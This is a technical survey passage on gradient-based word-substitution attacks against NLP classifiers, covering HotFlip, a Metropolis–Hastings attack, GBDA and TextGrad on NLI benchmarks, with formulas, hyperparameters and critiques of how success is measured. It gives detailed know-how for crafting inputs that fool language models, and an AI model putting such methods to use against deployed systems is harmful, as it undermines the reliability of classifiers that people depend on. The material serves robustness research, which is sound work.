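Beam search with a width of 10 fooled the news classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong label, and greedy search did worse. The difference between the two methods is small for NLI. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) reports attacks on a fine-tuned BERT using 1,000 SNLI pairs. The replacements came from neighbours in an embedding space adjusted to separate synonyms from antonyms, from HowNet, a database that breaks meanings down into basic units, and from WordNet. The lists of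 permitted words were short enough to run the model on the candidates instead of relying on HotFlip's estimate. The table gives the share of attacks that changed the prediction and, in brackets, the average number of model calls per success.

| Search method | Embedding neighbours | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 19.8% (7) | 87.3% (77) | 49.6% (19) |
| Beam search, width 8 | 20.1% (18) | 89.4% (125) | 52.6% (49) |
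| Genetic algorithm | 20.0% (78) | 89.0% (477) | 52.2% (250) |
| One word at a time, longest gradient first | 18.8% (5) | 68.4% (25) | 46.9% (10) |
| One word at a time, random order | 18.3% (5) | 82.6% (30) | 46.2% (11) |

Widening the beam from one to eight raised the success rate by at most three percentage points, whereas switching from embedding neighbours to HowNet more than quadrupled it. Some of the increase from HowNet may come from edits that changed the correct label, which Yoo and colleagues assumed stayed the same.

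Visiting words in order of gradient length worked barely better than random order with two of the sources, and much worse than random order with HowNet. A long gradient shows that the loss is sensitive to changes at that word, but a permitted replacement may not lie in a direction that raises the loss. HotFlip's dot product accounts for direction. However, greedy search with embedding neighbours succeeded after an average of seven model calls, so using gradients there could save few calls. HotFlip's estimate is most useful when the attacker has thousands of candidates.

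### HotFlip's rules for words

With no limits on the replacement, the highest-ranked word often makes no sense in context. In a demonstration by Wallace and colleagues, HotFlip changed the end of a favourable film review from "I would recommend it to anyone!" to "I would recommend it to inadequate!", and the model's prediction became negative.

Changing characters is less risky because readers can usually tell what the original word was. When Ebrahimi and colleagues asked crowd workers to classify news stories, the median accuracy was 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on stories with altered characters. They expected words to be different, since changing "good" to "bad" in a review should change the prediction. They therefore allowed a replacement only under these conditions:

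- The cosine similarity between the two words' embeddings is above 0.8.
- Both words have the same part of speech.
- The original word is not a stop word, meaning a very common word such as "the" or "of", because replacing one usually breaks the grammar.
- The new word is not another form of the original, as "walked" is of "walk".

*OutFlip* (2021), which adapts the method to generate training examples for systems that recognise users' requests, states the task as a constrained maximisation. Leaving out the conditions on stop words and word forms, the attacker chooses the position i and new word b that

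maximise ∂L/∂x_ib − ∂L/∂x_ia, subject to sim(a, b) ≥ 0.8 and POS(a) = POS(b),

where sim is cosine similarity and POS is the part of speech.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested these rules on a convolutional network trained to classify sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film reviews, as positive or negative. With one or two replacements, they could create only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the test sentences that the network had classified correctly. One example changes "good" to "terrific" in a sarcastic remark that "Enigma" is a good name for such an obtuse film. The sentence is still an insult, so its correct label is unchanged.

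Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such examples threaten word-level models less than character changes threaten character-level models. The low figure is partly due to the rules, however, since few words have many neighbours with a similarity above 0.8. TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks on language models, includes a version of HotFlip with the same similarity threshold, a beam width of 10 and a limit of two changed words.

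For NLI, the rules are too strict in some cases and too loose in others. They exclude harmless changes, such as "couch" to "bench" in the example about the dogs. But they can allow "dogs" to become "cats", since both are plural nouns and tend to have similar embeddings. The ban on replacing stop words is more useful here than in sentiment analysis, because lists of stop words usually include "no", "not", "all" and "some", which often determine the correct label.

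### Adding a language model: the Metropolis–Hastings attack

HotFlip's rules compare the new word with the old one but ignore how well it fits the rest of the sentence. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, used a language model to judge the fit. Their attack relies on Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard method for drawing samples from a probability distribution when only the relative probabilities are known. Here, the probability of a sentence x is proportional to

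π(x) = LM(x) · C(ỹ | x),

where LM(x) is the probability that the language model gives to the sentence and C(ỹ | x) is the probability that the attacked model gives to a wrong label ỹ. A sentence therefore scores well only if it is both fluent and misleading. The search repeats these steps:

1. Go to the next word in the sentence, or back to the first after reaching the end.
2. Score the possible replacements and keep the best 30.
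3. Compute π with each of the 30 in place, which requires running the attacked model, and pick one at random with probability proportional to π.
4. Accept the new sentence x′ or keep the current one.

The search stops when the prediction changes or after 200 proposals. The probability of accepting x′ is

min{1, π(x′) q(x | x′) / (π(x) q(x′ | x))},

where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. The attack can sometimes accept a sentence with a lower π, which helps it escape from dead ends.

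In step 2, the attack scores each candidate b by multiplying three numbers: its probability given the words before it, its probability given the words after it, and the cosine similarity between e_a − e_b and the gradient of the loss for the wrong label. It subtracts the new word's embedding, e_b, from the original word's, e_a, because the attacker wants this loss to fall.

Unlike HotFlip's dot product, a cosine ignores how far apart the words are. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the gradient for the wrong label is exactly opposite to g. The cosine is then 0.73 for d and 0.60 for b, so d ranks higher even without a similarity rule.

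Zhang and colleagues attacked an NLI model with 81.1% accuracy on SNLI, based on BiDAF, a network older than BERT. They used 500 pairs that the model had classified correctly and allowed at most 6,000 model calls per pair. They compared their attack with a version that doesn't use gradients but can insert and delete words as well as replace them, and with the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. The genetic attack keeps a population of edited sentences and favours those that most raise the probability of the wrong label. It combines two of them by picking each word at random from either one, then replaces one more word in the result.

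| Attack on SNLI | Success rate | Average model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 76.8% | 971.9 |
| Metropolis–Hastings without gradients | 86.6% | 681.7 |
| Metropolis–Hastings with gradients | 88.6% | 525.0 |

Ranking replacement words by gradient reduced the number of model calls by 23%. The full attack beat the genetic attack by roughly 12 percentage points, but the ranking accounts for only two of those points, or 10 of the 500 pairs.

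The comparison with the genetic attack is also unfair, as Yoo and colleagues point out, because the Metropolis–Hastings attack has no rule to preserve meaning. In the genetic attack, Alzantot and colleagues allowed only a word's eight nearest neighbours in an embedding space adjusted to bring synonyms together, then used a language model to narrow these to four. As with TextFooler, the higher success rate may come partly from looser rules, which here allow edits that change the correct label.

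This happens in one of Zhang and colleagues' examples. The premise is that a man is holding a microphone in front of his mouth, which entails the hypothesis "a male has a device near his mouth". Their attack replaced "mouth" with "home", and the prediction changed to neutral. Neutral is now the correct label because the premise doesn't specify where the man is, but the attack still counts as a success.

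Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unrestricted replacements are a problem for NLI and suggest limiting the distance between embeddings. Volunteers checked the labels of their edited film reviews, but for SNLI the volunteers only ranked fluency, placing the gradient version slightly below the genetic attack. It is therefore unclear how many of the 88.6% are valid attack examples. Yoo and colleagues left the attack out of their comparison because they couldn't replicate its results.

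## Optimising a distribution over words with GBDA

HotFlip uses the gradient at one word to estimate the effect of substituting another, and the estimate can be wrong because the two embeddings are often far apart. GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), the attack by Guo and colleagues, moves from one word to another in many small steps. It gives every token in the vocabulary a weight at every position, runs the model on the weighted mixture of embeddings, and adjusts the weights using a new gradient at each step. The search produces a probability distribution over sentences, and the attacker draws sentences from it until one changes the model's prediction.

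Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Add random noise to a table of scores and convert the result into weights.
2. Mix the embeddings of all the tokens according to these weights.
3. Run the attacked model on the mixture and compute a loss, with penalties for text that is unnatural or unlike the original.
4. Change the scores slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

### Scores and probabilities

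Suppose a text has n tokens and the vocabulary has V. GBDA keeps a matrix Θ with n rows and V columns, in which Θᵢⱼ is the score of vocabulary item j at position i. The softmax function turns each row into probabilities:

(πᵢ)ⱼ = exp(Θᵢⱼ) / Σᵥ exp(Θᵢᵥ),

where the sum runs over all V items. To draw a sentence z, the attacker picks a token for each position at random according to these probabilities. The aim is to find the scores that minimise the average loss over such sentences,

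E[ℓ(z, y; h)],

where h is the attacked model, y is the correct label of the original pair, and E stands for the average over random draws. HotFlip raises the model's training loss. The loss ℓ here works the other way round, since it is small when the model is wrong, so the attacker lowers it.

Gradient descent can't minimise this average directly. A tiny change in a score usually leaves the drawn token unchanged, so the derivative of the loss is zero. An attacker could instead draw many sentences and raise the scores of tokens that appear in the misleading ones. This works without derivatives, but the estimates vary a lot between samples.

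### The Gumbel-softmax draw

GBDA solves this problem with the Gumbel-softmax distribution, which two groups published independently in the same month. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) introduced the name, which Guo and colleagues use, in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) called it "Concrete" in *The Concrete Distribution*.

Both groups started from an older trick for making a random choice. For each item j, draw a number uᵢⱼ evenly between 0 and 1 and convert it into noise:

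gᵢⱼ = −log(−log uᵢⱼ).

Noise of this kind follows the Gumbel distribution. Add it to the scores and pick the item with the largest total. Each item then wins with exactly its softmax probability. The noise doesn't depend on the scores, so the only step without a useful derivative is picking the largest total. The two groups replaced that step with another softmax:

(π̃ᵢ)ⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ)/T).

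The result, π̃ᵢ, is a list of weights that add up to 1. The temperature T, a positive number, controls how evenly the weight is spread.

For example, suppose the vocabulary has only three words, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 at one position. The table shows a single draw at two temperatures.

| | couch | sofa | bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score Θ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Random number u | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
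| Noise g | 0.37 | 2.25 | −0.19 |
| Score plus noise | 2.37 | 3.25 | −0.19 |
| Weight at T = 1 | 0.286 | 0.692 | 0.022 |
| Weight at T = 0.25 | 0.028 | 0.972 | 0.000 |

"Sofa" wins this draw because its noise happened to be large, although "couch" would win about two draws in three. Dividing every total by T doesn't change their order, so the winner is the same at both temperatures. At the lower temperature, nearly all the weight is on "sofa", while at the higher one the draw is a blend of the candidate words.

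A low temperature gives more realistic inputs, but Jang and colleagues explain that it also makes the gradients vary more between draws. They usually started with a high temperature and lowered it during training. Facebook's *whitebox_attack.py*, the program that Guo and colleagues released, instead keeps the temperature at the software library's default of 1 throughout.

In one test by Jang and colleagues, a network predicted the bottom half of a handwritten digit from the top half, using internal variables that each took one of ten values. Training with Gumbel-softmax gave a loss of 59.0, compared with 73.1 for the derivative-free approach of sampling and rewarding. However, choosing among ten values is much easier than choosing among 30,000 tokens.

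### Running the model on a blend

To run the model on these weights, the attacker skips the usual embedding lookup and supplies a blended embedding instead:

e(π̃ᵢ) = Σⱼ (π̃ᵢ)ⱼ e(j),

where e(j) is the embedding of vocabulary item j. Suppose that embeddings have two coordinates, with "couch" at (1, 0), "sofa" at (0.9, 0.2) and "bench" at (0.5, 0.8). The draw above then gives a blend of (0.92, 0.16) at T = 1 and (0.90, 0.19) at T = 0.25. If one token had all the weight, the blend would equal that token's embedding and the model would behave exactly as it does on ordinary text.

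Every step from the scores to the loss is now differentiable. The chain rule gives

∂ℓ/∂Θᵢⱼ = (1/T) · (π̃ᵢ)ⱼ · (e(j) − e(π̃ᵢ)) · ∇ᵢ,

where ∇ᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position i. The last part is HotFlip's dot product, with the blend in place of the current word. Both attacks therefore prefer words that lie in a helpful direction, but GBDA measures that direction again at every step, from wherever the blend has moved.

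The formula also multiplies the dot product by the token's current weight. If ∇ᵢ is (1, −2) in the example at T = 1, the derivatives are 0.112 for "couch", −0.074 for "sofa" and −0.038 for "bench". Gradient descent therefore lowers the score of "couch" and raises the other two. "Bench" lies much further than "sofa" in the direction that lowers the loss, but its derivative is about half as large because it makes up only 2% of the blend.

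Guo and colleagues update the scores with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that largely removes this handicap. Adam divides each score's step by the recent size of that score's gradient, so even the score of a token with very little weight can rise quickly if its gradient keeps the same sign.

The model's training data contained no blends of words, so it may misclassify a sentence with a blend of "couch" and "bench" but classify the sentence correctly with either word. More generally, Maddison and colleagues state that gradients computed this way are biased estimates of the gradients for the discrete problem. GBDA therefore has to test actual sentences at the end.

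### The margin loss

The full objective combines the loss with two penalties:

L(Θ) = E[ℓ(e(π̃), y; h) + λ_lm · NLL(π̃) + λ_sim · (1 − R(x, π̃))].

NLL measures how unlikely a language model finds the text, and R is BERTScore, which measures the text's similarity to the original x. The coefficients λ_lm and λ_sim set the strength of the two penalties. Both are soft constraints, so the search can accept an unlikely word, or one that changes the meaning, if it misleads the model enough. HotFlip's similarity threshold is a hard constraint, so it rules out any substitution that falls below it, however much that substitution would mislead the model.

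For ℓ, Guo and colleagues chose the margin loss, which earlier attacks on image classifiers had used:

ℓ = max(φ_y − max_{k≠y} φ_k + κ, 0).

Here φ_y is the logit of the correct label, max_{k≠y} φ_k is the largest logit among the other labels, and κ is the margin by which the attacker wants a wrong label to win. For an entailment pair with logits of 3.1 for entailment, 0.4 for neutral and −1.2 for contradiction, a κ of 5 gives a loss of 3.1 − 0.4 + 5 = 7.7. The loss reaches zero when the logit of a wrong label exceeds that of entailment by 5, which makes the wrong label about 150 times as probable as entailment.

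With κ at zero, the search could stop as soon as a wrong label became as probable as the correct one for a blend, and many real sentences drawn afterwards might still be classified correctly. A positive margin leaves room for this difference between blends and real sentences. Guo and colleagues tried values of 3, 5 and 10 on separate data and kept the one that worked best. These correspond to a wrong label that is about 20, 150 or 22,000 times as probable as the correct one.

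Once a draw reaches the margin, the margin loss stays at zero, and only the two penalties still affect the scores. They pull the text back towards something natural and close to the original. Facebook's program also offers an alternative, the negative of the usual training loss. This has no floor, so it keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

### The likelihood term

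A causal language model reads text from left to right and gives a probability to each possible next token. The negative log-likelihood of a sentence is

NLL(z) = −Σᵢ log p(zᵢ | z₁ … zᵢ₋₁),

so it is low when every token is fairly predictable from those before it. Dividing by the number of tokens and exponentiating gives the perplexity, a more familiar measure of how unexpected a text is.

For a blend, Guo and colleagues average the log-probabilities using the blend's weights:

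NLL(π̃) = −Σᵢ Σⱼ (π̃ᵢ)ⱼ log p(j | e(π̃₁) … e(π̃ᵢ₋₁)).

If the language model gives "couch" a probability of 10%, "sofa" 5% and "bench" 1%, the blend at T = 1 adds about 2.8 to the sum, compared with 2.3 for "couch" alone. A replacement also affects the probabilities of the words after it, so the term can penalise a word that fits the words before it but makes the rest of the sentence unlikely.

Facebook's program averages the language-model term over positions, whereas the published formula sums it, so the penalty on a 20-token text is about 20 times weaker for the same λ_lm. The program also gives the language model the premise and hypothesis as one continuous text, so the penalty for a word in the hypothesis depends partly on how likely the word is after the premise.

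### BERTScore

A fluent edit can still change the meaning entirely, so the last term uses BERTScore to compare the edited text with the original. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to judge machine translations and image captions against a human-written reference. Older measures count shared words or phrases. For the reference "people like foreign cars", two widely used ones give a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars".

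BERTScore runs the reference text and the new text through a pretrained transformer and takes each token's contextual vector. It scales every vector to length 1, so that dot products equal cosine similarities, and matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other. Recall (R) is the average of these best similarities over the reference's tokens, and precision (P) is the average over the new text's tokens. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R).

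GBDA uses only recall, in a version that gives rare words more influence:

R(x, z) = Σᵢ wᵢ maxⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ).

The vectors uᵢ and vⱼ represent the tokens of the original text x and the edited text z. The weight wᵢ is the inverse document frequency of token xᵢ, divided by the total for the text so that the weights sum to 1. Inverse document frequency is the negative logarithm of the share of sentences that contain the token, so it is small for "the" and large for "saxophone". For the soft constraint, GBDA computes the vectors vⱼ from the blend.

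Suppose an original text has three tokens with weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and their best matches in the edited text have similarities of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.85. Recall is then 0.49 + 0.099 + 0.34 = 0.929, so the penalty before weighting is 1 − 0.929 = 0.071. With λ_sim at 100, the penalty adds 7.1 to the objective, nearly as much as the margin loss of 7.7 in the example above.

Guo and colleagues chose λ_sim from the range 20 to 200. They needed a large multiplier, probably because raw similarity scores vary so little. Zhang and colleagues found that the scores occupy only part of the possible range from −1 to 1, and proposed rescaling them so that a random pair of sentences scores about zero. GBDA uses the original scores. In attacks on a news classifier, a higher λ_sim gave milder edits, but the attacker had to try more sentences to fool other models.

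GBDA computes BERTScore with vectors from the same causal language model as the likelihood term, rather than from BERT, so each vector reflects only the words up to that point. Facebook's program takes these vectors from the final layer by default. Zhang and colleagues instead chose the layer that best matched human ratings for each network, since earlier work had found intermediate layers more useful for comparing meanings. Their evidence that BERTScore agrees with human judgement, from 363 translation and captioning systems, therefore doesn't directly apply to GBDA's version.

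The program also computes the score over the whole premise–hypothesis pair, which creates a weakness specific to NLI. Consider the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis "The dogs are outdoors". If "cats" replaces "dogs" in the hypothesis, the original "dogs" can still find a close match in the premise. Recall doesn't include a match for "cats", so the replacement may lower the score very little, even though it changes the correct label from entailment to contradiction.

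The objective has no term for whether the edited pair keeps its original label. The margin loss always uses the original label y, so it rewards any edit that moves the model's prediction away from y, even one that changes the true label to match the new prediction. The penalties make large changes of meaning less likely, but they measure similarity to the original text, not whether the relation between the two sentences still holds.

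### The starting scores

At the start, GBDA sets the score of each original token to 12 or 15 and every other score to 0. With BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, the probability of keeping the original token at a position is

exp(C) / (exp(C) + 30,521),

where C is the starting score. Since exp(12) is about 163,000 and exp(15) about 3.27 million, the two choices lead to quite different starting points for a 20-token text:

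| Starting score | Probability of keeping a token | Expected changes | Chance that nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.84 | 3.2 | 3% |
| 15 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 83% |

Each change at this stage is a random pick from the whole vocabulary. With a starting value of 12, nearly every sentence drawn at first therefore contains some nonsense, which the search has to remove while looking for misleading words. A starting value of 10 would be much worse, because each token would have only a 42% chance of being kept. With a very high starting value, the other tokens would have almost no weight in any blend and therefore, by the chain rule above, almost no gradient.

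With a starting value of 12, the original token has the largest weight in 84% of draws, but in a typical draw at T = 1 it supplies only about 40% of the blend. Thousands of tiny weights on other tokens make up the rest. With a starting value of 15, the original token supplies about 93%.

### The search settings

Guo and colleagues give the following settings for attacks on all their models:

| Setting | Value |
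|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam |
| Learning rate | 0.3 |
| Draws per iteration (batch size) | 10 |
| Iterations | 100 |
| Margin κ | 3, 5 or 10 |
| Likelihood weight λ_lm | 1 |
| Similarity weight λ_sim | 20 to 200 |

A learning rate of 0.3 would be very high for training a network but is reasonable here, because the scores have to change a lot. With Adam, a score whose gradient stays steady moves by about 0.3 per iteration. If the objective consistently favours a replacement, the replacement's score rises from 0 while the original token's score falls from 15, and the two can meet after about 25 iterations. A hundred iterations are therefore enough for a word to change, and even to change back if the penalties later favour the original.

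The search runs 1,000 blends through the attacked model and the language model, with a backward pass each time. This takes far more computation than HotFlip's beam search needs for two edits. Guo and colleagues report about 20 seconds per example, similar to BERT-Attack, which needs no gradients but tries many edits one at a time.

For NLI, the attacker chooses whether to edit the premise or the hypothesis. Facebook's program sets the gradient to zero for the other sentence, so its scores stay fixed, but the program still adds noise to them in every draw. If each original token starts with a score of 15, nearly one draw in five gives another token more weight than the original somewhere in a 22-token premise. A search that edits the hypothesis is therefore optimised partly on corrupted premises, although the program restores the exact premise before testing any sentence.

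### Drawing real sentences

After the last iteration, the program stops using blends and draws one token for each position from the softmax probabilities. It converts the tokens into text, tokenises that text again and runs the model on it. Maddison and colleagues proved that rounding a Gumbel-softmax draw to its largest weight selects each token with exactly its softmax probability, at any temperature. The final sentences therefore come from the distribution that the scores define, even though the search used blends.

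The program stops at the first sentence that the model misclassifies, or after 100 attempts, so the attack can succeed even if the model classifies most sentences from the distribution correctly. If it misclassifies only 3% of them, the chance of finding at least one such sentence in 100 draws is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. This helps to explain how GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy on matched MNLI pairs from 84.6% to 5.5% when it edited hypotheses.

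However, because the attack stops at the first sentence that flips the model's prediction, it may return a clumsy sentence even if the next draw would have been natural and equally misleading. The program applies the two penalties to the blends during the search but doesn't compute them again for the final sentences. Guo and colleagues point out that an attacker could add a hard filter here, such as removing unnatural sentences by hand, but they only checked that the model was wrong.

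### Limits of the method

GBDA can only replace tokens. The matrix has a fixed number of rows, so the sampler outputs as many tokens as the original text has. For example, the attack can change "couch" to "bench", but not to "park bench" without replacing a neighbouring word. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction may make the results less natural, and that the method can't easily be extended to insertions and deletions.

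The attack also samples the token at each position independently. Suppose "A dog is" and "Two dogs are" are both good openings, and the scores give equal probability to the two options at each of the three positions. Only two of the eight combinations are grammatical, so three-quarters of the draws would be ungrammatical mixtures such as "Two dog is". The likelihood term discourages such a distribution because the language model evaluates the positions together during the search. But no set of scores can make both versions likely and the mixtures unlikely, so the search can only avoid the mixtures by favouring one version.

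The matrix is also far larger than the edit requires. A single replacement consists of a position and a new token, but for a 20-token text GBDA adjusts 20 × 30,522, or about 610,000, scores, almost exactly one for each possible one-token replacement. Guo and colleagues note that most of their examples need only a few changes and suggest looking for a smaller set of parameters. The objective also doesn't count changed words, so an attacker who wants a one-word edit has to add that restriction.

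Finally, the language model has to share the attacked model's tokeniser. The weights in a blend refer to numbered vocabulary items, so the likelihood term would be meaningless if item 5,000 were "dog" in one model and "ing" in the other. The two models can have different embeddings, since each computes the blend from its own table. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-2 as a classifier, and could use the original GPT-2 as the language model when attacking it. BERT had no matching causal model, so they trained one on Wikipedia articles. That model's likelihoods may be a less reliable measure of fluency than those of a model trained on more varied text, particularly for MNLI's telephone conversations and fiction.

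### An earlier attack and later comparisons

*Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen et al., 2018) had already used the Gumbel-softmax to attack text classifiers. Its Gumbel Attack trains one neural network on a whole dataset to predict which words to replace in any text, then trains another to choose the replacements from the 500 most frequent words. Like GBDA, it uses blended embeddings, which here let gradients from the attacked model reach the two networks.

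Once trained, Gumbel Attack can edit a new text without running the attacked model, which makes it fast on large datasets. Its simpler companion, Greedy Attack, tests each word and each candidate replacement directly. This takes roughly 2,800 model calls for five changes to a 326-word film review, but Yang and colleagues rate it as more successful. GBDA is slower than a trained attacker because it starts a new search for every text, but it can use the whole vocabulary and adapt to the particular sentence. It also adds penalties for unnatural and unfaithful text, whereas the objectives in Gumbel Attack reward only a changed prediction.

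Researchers now use GBDA as a standard baseline, including in tasks that have little to do with classifiers. In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) looked for paraphrases of written requests that make models worse at outlining the requested object in a picture. An attack counted as successful if a language model and two automatic filters accepted the paraphrase and the outline became at least 5% less accurate. Across six models and two datasets, GBDA succeeded on 2% to 19% of requests. Asking a language model for a paraphrase succeeded on 21% to 33%, and their own method, which edits a vector representing the whole sentence, succeeded on 28% to 53%.

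Zinkovich and colleagues attribute GBDA's weakness partly to the fact that it can only replace tokens, which leaves few ways to rephrase a request. Their test is stricter than NLI requires, but the low rates still suggest that GBDA's soft constraints often fail to preserve meaning.

Another experiment separates how well GBDA lowers a loss from how well it produces sensible text. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, instructed a language model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They then tried to recover the hidden instruction by searching for the prompt that made those numbers most probable. They ran GBDA with the usual learning rate and ten draws per iteration, but for 500 iterations.

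The average loss on the numbers was 0.523 with no prompt and 0.410 with the true instruction. GBDA reached 0.452, lower than the other attacks that search directly over tokens, including GCG, a close relative of HotFlip. But its prompts were gibberish, and none of the 20 named the animal. When Hu and colleagues added a fluency penalty, the prompts became more readable but the loss rose to 0.558, higher than with no prompt. Their own method, which first optimises a prompt made of unrestricted vectors and then has the model put it into words, named the animal in 18 of 20 runs.

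The search in that experiment was harder than in an attack on an NLI model, which starts from a fluent sentence and may need to change only one word. GBDA also had no original text to stay close to, so the experiment did not use BERTScore.

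## Restricting the search to small, valid edits

GBDA's objective doesn't count changed words, so a successful attack may change one word or five. One-word edits are the easiest to judge, because a reader only has to decide whether one substitution affects the relation between the sentences. An attacker can get such edits by limiting the search beforehand or trimming its results afterwards.

### Soft and hard constraints

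Guo and colleagues describe two ways to keep an edited text x′ close to the original x. A hard constraint puts a limit ε on the distance ρ between them:

minimise ℓ(x′) subject to ρ(x, x′) ≤ ε.

A soft constraint adds the distance to the loss ℓ, multiplied by a weight λ:

minimise ℓ(x′) + λ · ρ(x, x′).

GBDA uses the soft form because gradient descent can minimise it directly when ρ is differentiable. But a soft constraint only penalises distance, so no weight guarantees a fixed limit on the number of changed words. Suppose changing one more word lowers the margin loss by 0.5 and BERTScore recall by 0.02. With similarity weights of 10, 20 and 50, the penalty rises by 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, so the change lowers the total objective at the first two weights but not at the third. If the same change lowered the margin loss by 2, it would lower the total at all three weights.

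Guo and colleagues compared these three weights in attacks on news classifiers. The lowest gave the most aggressive edits, which also fooled other models after the fewest attempts. The right weight also depends on the data. *TEXTGRAD* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) compared GBDA with its own attack, using a weight of 50 for MNLI and film reviews and 200 for three other datasets, where smaller weights gave very poor text.

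Hou and colleagues let every attack except GBDA change at most 25% of the words, so GBDA's results in their comparison were not obtained under the same limit. Percentage limits are also awkward for NLI. The SNLI hypotheses in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) range from two to 30 words, so a 25% limit would allow no changes in the shortest and seven in the longest. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) introduced a library that accepts either a percentage or a fixed number as the limit. The library can also forbid changes to the premise, to stop words, or to words that the attack has already replaced.

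An attack that may replace only a few words can still change the correct label. In one of GBDA's successful attacks on MNLI, the premise is that pesticide concentrations should not exceed certain official values, and the hypothesis begins "There is no assigned value". GBDA replaced "no" with "varying", and the prediction moved from contradiction to entailment. The new hypothesis is clumsy, but it no longer contradicts the premise, so the prediction should have changed. A ban on replacing stop words, like HotFlip's, would have prevented this edit.

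### How TextGrad works

TextGrad, the attack by Hou and colleagues, combines a gradient search with a hard limit. It has separate variables for where to edit and what to insert. The variable zᵢ is 1 if the attack edits position i and 0 if it doesn't. The variable uᵢⱼ is 1 if the attack chooses candidate j for that position. The constraints are

Σᵢ zᵢ ≤ k and Σⱼ uᵢⱼ = 1 for every i,

where k is the largest number of positions that the attack may edit. In terms of embeddings, the input at position i is

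(1 − zᵢ) e(xᵢ) + zᵢ Σⱼ uᵢⱼ e(sᵢⱼ),

where xᵢ is the original token and sᵢⱼ is candidate j. Before the search starts, a masked language model, which predicts words from the text on both sides, supplies the candidates. With 50 candidates per position, a 20-token text needs 1,020 variables, compared with about 610,000 in GBDA.

Gradient descent can't move a variable that must be either 0 or 1. TextGrad therefore lets each one take any value between 0 and 1, and treats these relaxed values as probabilities. Each iteration has four steps:

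1. Draw 20 edited texts at random, using the relaxed values of z to decide which positions to edit and those of u to pick the candidates.
2. Run the attacked model on each text, compute the gradients of the objective, and average them.
3. Move the relaxed values a short distance in the direction that lowers the objective.
4. Replace the result with the nearest values that satisfy the constraints.

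GBDA runs the model on blends of embeddings, whereas TextGrad runs it only on actual tokens. It then applies the gradients from those texts to the relaxed values, as if no random draw had come between them. From the expression for the input, the derivatives for one draw are

∂ℓ/∂zᵢ = (Σⱼ uᵢⱼ e(sᵢⱼ) − e(xᵢ)) · ∇ᵢ and ∂ℓ/∂uᵢⱼ = zᵢ e(sᵢⱼ) · ∇ᵢ,

where ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at position i in the drawn text. The first is HotFlip's estimate for the candidate in that draw. The second is zero wherever the draw leaves the original token in place, so one draw provides information about candidates only at the positions it edits. Averaging over 20 draws covers more positions and makes the gradients less erratic. When Hou and colleagues removed the random sampling, the success rate fell by 6% to 14%.

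The attack loss is

ℓ = max(φ_t − max_{k≠t} φ_k, 0),

where φ stands for the logits and t is the label that the model gave to the original text. This is GBDA's margin loss with a margin of zero. For logits of 3.1, 0.4 and −1.2, the loss is 2.7. As soon as another label catches up, the loss and its gradient are both zero, so this part of the objective switches off and the search works only on fluency. GBDA needs a positive margin because a real sentence may not fool the model even when a blend does. TextGrad has less need of one, since it already tests real tokens. However, because t is the predicted label and not necessarily the correct one, an evaluator has to leave out pairs that the model got wrong from the start.

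The fluency term is

Σᵢ zᵢ Σⱼ uᵢⱼ (m(sᵢⱼ) − m(xᵢ)),

where m is the masked language model's loss for a token in that position, which is low for an expected word. If m is 2.0 for the original token and 3.5 for its replacement, the edit adds 1.5. The term scores each position separately, so it can miss two replacements that fit the sentence individually but clash with each other.

After 20 iterations, TextGrad samples 20 final texts and keeps the successful one with the lowest perplexity under GPT-2. If none succeeds, it restarts from different initial values, up to ten times, though it averaged fewer than two restarts. On MNLI, it flipped more predictions than any of the seven attacks it was compared with, including GBDA and HotFlip.

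### What a budget of one does

The last step of each iteration, called projection, enforces the budget k. It first clips the values, setting negative ones to 0 and those above 1 to 1. If the total is still more than k, it subtracts the same amount from every value and clips again, choosing the amount that makes the total exactly k.

Suppose k is 1 and the attack may edit three words of the hypothesis "The pets are sitting on a couch":

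| | pets | sitting | couch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the gradient step | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.70 |
| After subtracting 0.25 and clipping | 0.35 | 0 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The projection has ruled out "sitting" for now, but "pets" and "couch" could still be edited. TextGrad samples each position independently, so a draw from these values edits exactly one word 54.5% of the time, no words 22.75% of the time, and both words 22.75% of the time. The budget caps the average number of edits at one, but a single draw can exceed it unless the search puts all the weight on one position.

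TextGrad's projection follows the one in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which describes an attack that adds and removes links in a graph. Both attacks draw their final edits at random, but the graph attack accepts only draws that stay within the budget. Hou and colleagues describe choosing TextGrad's final text by success and perplexity alone, so an attacker who needs one-word edits should also reject draws that exceed the budget.

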